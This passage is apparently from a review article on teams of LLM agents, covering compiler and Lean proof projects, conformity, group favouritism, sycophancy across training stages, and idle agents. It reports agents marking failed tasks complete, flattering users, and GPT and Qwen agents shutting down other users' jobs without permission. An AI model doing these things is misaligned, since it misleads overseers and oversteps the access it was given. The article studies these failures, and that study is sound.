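The team got stuck when it tried to compile the Linux kernel. Compiling the kernel is a single large job, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handle the rest. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the files the agents' compiler had handled. Different agents could now find different bugs, so this change to the task was enough to make more than one agent useful.

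Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He warns that the program checking the work must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, software can check agents' work almost perfectly. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its software verifies every logical step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the Lean version, which has 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

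Even with Lean, several early attempts failed. The agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University lab DAPLab (2026) helped build. Prove2Me keeps a graph showing which theorems depend on which, and agents use it to decide what to prove next. Because it stores statements separately from proofs, one agent can use a theorem while another is still proving it. This lets agents work in parallel on an argument that looks serial. The graph also makes it hard to neglect a difficult theorem, since the final proof remains incomplete until that theorem is proved.

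Using unproved statements wastes effort if they turn out to be false. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone worked on them, and caught several false ones early. In one excerpt, an agent accepts a teammate's objection and abandons its planned proof. In another, an agent realises that a step its teammate expected to take days depends on a result the project had expected to take months. Both excerpts show agents correcting each other, but Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they don't show how often agents missed errors or accepted bad objections.

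A bad review could waste time on this project, but it could not make Lean accept an invalid proof. Lean's result doesn't depend on how many agents agree or how confident they sound. This strictness matters in a proof of this size. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a 0.1% chance of containing an undetected error, about 30 would be wrong on average, and the chance that all were correct would be practically zero.

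Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the right one. For Fermat's Last Theorem, another program confirmed that the agents' final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. Checking a whole library is harder because every definition matters. Axiom Math, a startup, announced in November 2026 that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that these agents worked in a loose hierarchy and found their own tasks. The company worried most about keeping thousands of connected definitions and theorems consistent. Although Lean would reject a proof that used incompatible definitions, it would accept correct proofs about a definition that no mathematician intended.

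Google (2026) also reports successes that did not depend on agents' opinions of their own work. One of its teams used Lean to prove a conjecture by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Another wrote a processor simulator whose timing differed from that of real hardware by 0.71%.

### What case reports can show

A case report can show that something is possible, such as 2,000 agents working on one program without stalling. It can also reveal failures nobody had thought to test for, such as a lead agent that stops delegating. It can't show how often teams fail, because companies are more likely to publicise their successes. If twenty companies each attempted a project with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would have a success to announce is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

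Selection also happens within a project. Lin says that Cursor wanted its research projects to succeed and changed the instructions along the way. The published design is therefore the result of many adjustments to suit one project, and it may not work as well on the first attempt at another.

Successful runs are also hard to compare. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents later formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in about 30 hours. That is almost nine times as fast as the first run, but the team also used a newer model, and the first proof was already public. The larger team may explain only part of the speedup.

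Reports of failures are selective too. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that interacting agents can amplify misinformation, consume resources uncontrollably and report failed tasks as complete. These cases are useful warnings, but they don't show how common the problems are in ordinary work.

Companies could learn more from the runs they already have. Cursor logged its agents' messages and commands with timestamps, so it could check whether agents chose smaller tasks after losing work to a conflict. If they chose equally small tasks before any conflict, fear of losing work would be a poor explanation for their caution.

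## Comparisons with people and the sources of the behaviour

Direct comparisons between agents and people are rare. Cursor's agents may have avoided hard tasks for the same reasons cautious programmers do, but no one gave the same project to a team of people. People pooled their facts better than GPT-4.1 did on the hidden-profile tasks, but the human productivity curves came from other kinds of work, such as rope-pulling. Two studies from autumn 2026 make closer comparisons. In one, agents started from the answers of real discussion groups and agreed far more often than the people had. In the other, agents favoured their own group, but mainly because they had seen its members do so. Other researchers have tested models at successive stages of training to find where such behaviour comes from.

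### Replaying human discussions

The Wason selection task is a logic puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The correct choice is to turn over every card showing a vowel or an odd number, because only those cards can break the rule.

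In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used agents to replay 100 human group discussions of this puzzle. Each agent started from one participant's answer from before the discussion, because agents would mostly have solved the puzzle on their own. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either its chat mode or a mode that reasons before answering. The table gives the share of groups whose members all ended with the same answer, right or wrong.

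| Groups | People | Chat agents | Reasoning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 45 in which every person spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| All 100, messages visible | 24% to 57% | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| All 100, messages hidden | – | 31.0% | 91.0% |

The human figure for all 100 groups depends on how the scoring treats silent members. About a fifth of the participants never posted, compared with 0.2% of the agents, and one silent member with an outdated answer is enough to break unanimity. Shao chose the fairer comparison of 45 groups only after seeing the results, but a separate comparison based on the answers people submitted gave almost the same gaps of 34 and 44 points.

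The chat agents and the reasoning agents seem to have agreed for different reasons. Chat agents rarely agreed unless they could read each other's messages, and reading them raised the share of groups that agreed on a *wrong* answer from 4.7% to 32.0%. Reasoning agents mostly agreed without reading any messages. The groups had about four members, and if four agents each independently find the right answer 98% of the time, all four will match in about 92% of groups without any social process. Only 17% of the reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout, so many of these groups had stopped representing the people they were meant to replay.

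Shao also replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", in case the agents had memorised the classic puzzle. The reasoning agents still agreed in 98.7% of groups, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not hide the messages in this version, so the agents may have either misread the new rule in the same way or persuaded each other of the wrong answer.

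In a small second study, by contrast, agents replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring and stuck to their assigned opinions more firmly than the 20 people had. Five groups are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that agents may not agree more than people do on questions with no right answer.

### Favouritism without loyalty

People tend to favour members of their own group even when an experimenter assigns the groups arbitrarily. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) looked for the same tendency in about 4,400 small societies of agents. In the basic version, eight agents belonged to two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and logged what it gave and received. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions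 under different conditions. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus those it gave to the outsider.

In the twelve models with a clear effect, the group label alone produced a median of about 6 points of favouritism when agents could not keep any points themselves, and about 2 when they could. Just deleting the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing cut all-or-nothing splits from more than half of decisions to a quarter. Chen interprets this as a sign that models are more inclined to act out their group membership when the choice does not affect their own points.

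This weakens some of the earlier evidence that the behaviour is human-like. The agents that Soffer and colleagues assigned to coloured groups also had nothing to lose by siding with their own group, although they were answering questions, which is a different task from sharing points.

Once giving had a cost, most of the favouritism came from the history of the group. Chen wrote scripted versions of that history to find out what agents took from it. The table shows the resulting favouritism in four of the eighteen models. Negative numbers mean agents gave more to the outsider.

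| What the agent had seen | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favoured itself | 6.4 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone split evenly | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Its own group favoured the other | −6.4 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Groups favoured themselves, but this groupmate was stingy and this outsider generous | −1.6 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

All eighteen models favoured the outsider after watching their own group do so, which loyalty can't explain. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions in the unscripted games, but it still copied favouritism when other agents showed it first.

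Chen uses the reversal to answer a common objection, that models merely repeat famous experiments from their training data. A model repeating the textbook result would favour its own group whatever it had just seen. The models may instead be continuing a pattern, which language models are good at, when they see a log of Blue agents repeatedly giving to Gold. But that doesn't explain why, in the table, most models rewarded a generous outsider over a stingy groupmate, or why Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group far more readily than favouritism towards its own.

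The models also match people only partly. People often judge a groupmate who misbehaves more harshly than an outsider for the same behaviour, but several models gave a cheat from their own group between 1 and 4.3 points more than a cheat from outside it. The results for smaller models also depend on wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini.

### Human text or human approval?

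Developers first train a base model to predict text, most of it written by people, then tune it on examples of requests and good responses. Many add preference training, in which people or other models choose between pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the preferred kind. If agents conform because they imitate human writing, base models should conform too, but if they conform because training rewards agreement, conformity should rise during preference training.

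*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. Each model answered an MMLU question after several other participants had all given the same wrong answer. In every pair, the tuned version conformed less than the base version, and the difference was large for Llama 3 and Gemma 2. These models are old, but the result counts somewhat against the view that agents defer to their peers because developers trained them to please.

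Base models may conform without having learned to do so from text by people who conform, because after five lines reading "I choose B", another B is a likely continuation. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the repeated answers with one sentence stating that all the earlier participants had chosen B. The model conformed less, although the prompt still gave the group's answer. Repetition therefore seems to cause some of the conformity, which fits the finding that most of the effect remains when the repeated claim isn't attributed to a speaker.

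The argument for human approval has a simple mathematical core. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of change depends on whether agreeing with the user goes together with a higher reward. If a model agrees with probability *p*, this relationship (the covariance) equals

*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for disagreeing).

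A small amount of preference training will make a model agree more if its raters like hearing that they are right, and could make it agree less if they value corrections.

In practice, the effect seems to go both ways. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Averaging their results over the three models gives the following:

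| Behaviour | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Validates or indulges the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the change came earlier, with instruction tuning. The first row is the closest to a debate, and the base models did worst there, as they did when Zhu and colleagues tested them with peers. The other rows partly support Pappu and colleagues' suspicion that agents compromise with experts because training made them agreeable, though the stage responsible may be instruction tuning rather than preference training.

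In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 models across 741 training checkpoints. They gave each model a verdict on a moral question, presented as its own, and had a user object. Most models already gave way before post-training (instruction tuning and preference training). This tendency doesn't necessarily come from ordinary human writing, because one OLMo model became much more likely to yield soon after its developers added instruction-style examples to the later part of its pretraining.

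Post-training mattered more for *which* questions a model yielded on. Huang and Cai could predict these questions well from the same model's previous training stage, but poorly from another model built on the same base. Two differently tuned versions of one base model would tend to yield on different questions, so they might make better teammates than exact copies, although the study did not test them in teams.

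Preference training can spread flattery even when raters don't prefer it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can learn to flatter from neutral-looking examples because of which models wrote them.

Most of this research measures deference to users, and deference to peers may work differently. But the two could be linked, because developers often pass a teammate's message to an agent in the user role. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests that rewarding cooperative behaviour may also teach models to defer to views attributed to other people. A peer experiment on the saved stages that Huang and Cai used would test this directly.

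### How training made one agent idle

Training a team together can also lead one agent to contribute less. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* examines a system called ReMA, in which a planner and a solver take turns on mathematics problems. Both run on the same model, and training rewards them only for the final answer. During training, the solver increasingly returned blank messages or copied the planner.

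The researchers measured each agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model's attention and checking how much the next message changed. Both agents had influence before training, but afterwards the solver's was close to zero.

One study traced part of the problem of idle agents to a term in the training objective that divides the learning signal by the number of turns. Suppose one run reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short run and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces each turn of the short run three times as strongly, other things being equal. Early in training, runs with an idle solver tended to be shorter, so the system learned to leave the solver out.

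The paper states that short runs also receive a smaller penalty when they fail. Its formula implies a larger one, because the greater weight on short runs magnifies penalties as well as rewards. The bias towards idleness is therefore clear only for successful runs.

Removing the division helped but was not enough. The researchers also rewarded messages that influenced later steps and let the solver discard its earlier work and start again. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the original team averaged 52.0% on seven mathematics tests, below the 55.1% of a single agent trained in a similar way. With all the changes, the team averaged 58.4%.

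This is some of the clearest evidence of an agent contributing less because it is in a team, and the cause was an error in the training objective. That error can't explain idleness in teams whose models never trained together, which includes most of the teams in the experiments on effort.

### Loafing without a motive

Economists and psychologists usually explain human loafing by individual incentives. Suppose one member's extra effort earns a group of eight a bonus of 8 points, shared equally, but causes that member fatigue equivalent to losing 2 points. The group would gain overall, but the member would receive 1 point and lose 2, and so would be better off holding back. An agent working towards a shared goal normally faces no such trade-off, because it receives no private share of the result and the developer pays for its tokens. If it does less in a team, there must be another cause.

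One reply is that a model can copy a disposition without its motive. Someone who learns a language from nervous speakers may pick up their hesitations without being nervous. Similarly, a model could learn from human writing that members of large committees leave things to others. Chen's label effect looks a little like this, since the models displayed group loyalty when doing so had no downside and mostly stopped when it did.

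This reply can explain almost anything. Human writing also describes people who do far more than their share, so copying alone doesn't predict whether an agent will slack or overwork. A useful version would specify which cues trigger the behaviour. If agents have copied human loafing, for example, they should do less when told that nobody can identify their contribution, even though being identified would not harm them. The experiments on effort described earlier did not test this.

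Some group failures can occur without a motive or a copied disposition. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. If all nine reason alike and choose the larger service, they complete six jobs instead of the possible eight. Giving each agent a different number to work with reduced the loss, while giving all nine the same number produced markedly worse results in two of the models. The agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, but the cases differed in whether all nine made the same choice at once.

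### When agents do have separate interests

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that did have something to compete for, because each served a different user and the users shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared them with a single agent that served everyone. In the budget task, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

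Some agents put their own users first. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so selfishness doesn't seem to be what held the teams back.

A bigger problem was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This resembles the bystander effect Darley and Latané found in people, though the larger teams also faced different scenarios. Self-interest is a poor explanation, because an agent that never submits a job also fails its own user. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

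Having a lead did not help with another task, in which agents arranged a shared meal or booking. Letting only a lead check out rescued 47% of the failed Opus 5 runs, but running them again without this change rescued 46%. In at least 94% of runs, agents had sent the relevant request to the agent placing the order, but the request was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47% to 67%. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73%. An agent may look from the outcome as if it ignored a teammate, but often it had not yet seen the message.

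A single agent differs from a team in two ways, because it has every request in one context and is responsible for every user. In the clinic task, GPT-5.6 Sol's team trailed the single agent by 36 points when patients' details arrived over several calls, but by only 4 when each patient gave them all in one call. Much of the 36-point gap therefore came from divided information. Researchers could isolate the effect of divided interests by keeping the agents separate but telling each one to serve all the users.

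### Are the social terms worth keeping?

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that many "multi-agent" systems barely qualify for the name. Developers train most models individually to answer users, then script their cooperation through prompts and workflows. Some teams amount to a majority vote. On this view, calling a badly designed vote among five copies of a model "groupthink" is misleading and draws attention away from solutions that computer scientists worked out decades ago.

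Cursor's trouble with locks supports the last point. But the argument is weaker against recent teams, whose agents work at the same time, choose tasks and correct each other. La Malfa and colleagues also acknowledge the opposing view that good orchestration may be enough without any social training. According to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), Tsedal Neeley of Harvard Business School similarly describes the problems of agent teams as mainly management problems.

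The best argument for the social terms is that they have suggested remedies that work. Research on diffusion of responsibility suggests naming one responsible agent, which helped in the hospital experiments. Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate, and Zhu and colleagues found that models were less likely to follow the majority when another participant gave a wrong answer different from the majority's.

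A successful remedy doesn't prove that the failure had the same cause as in people. The extra wrong answer may have worked by interrupting the repetition of another. Other borrowed remedies have been less reliable. Soffer and colleagues cite research in which a few correct answers reduced conformity on visual tasks, but a single correct ally increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions. Even the devil's advocate worked somewhat differently than it does in people. Dissent reduces human conformity less on matters of opinion than on matters of fact, but it worked equally well on both in the models Zhu and colleagues tested.
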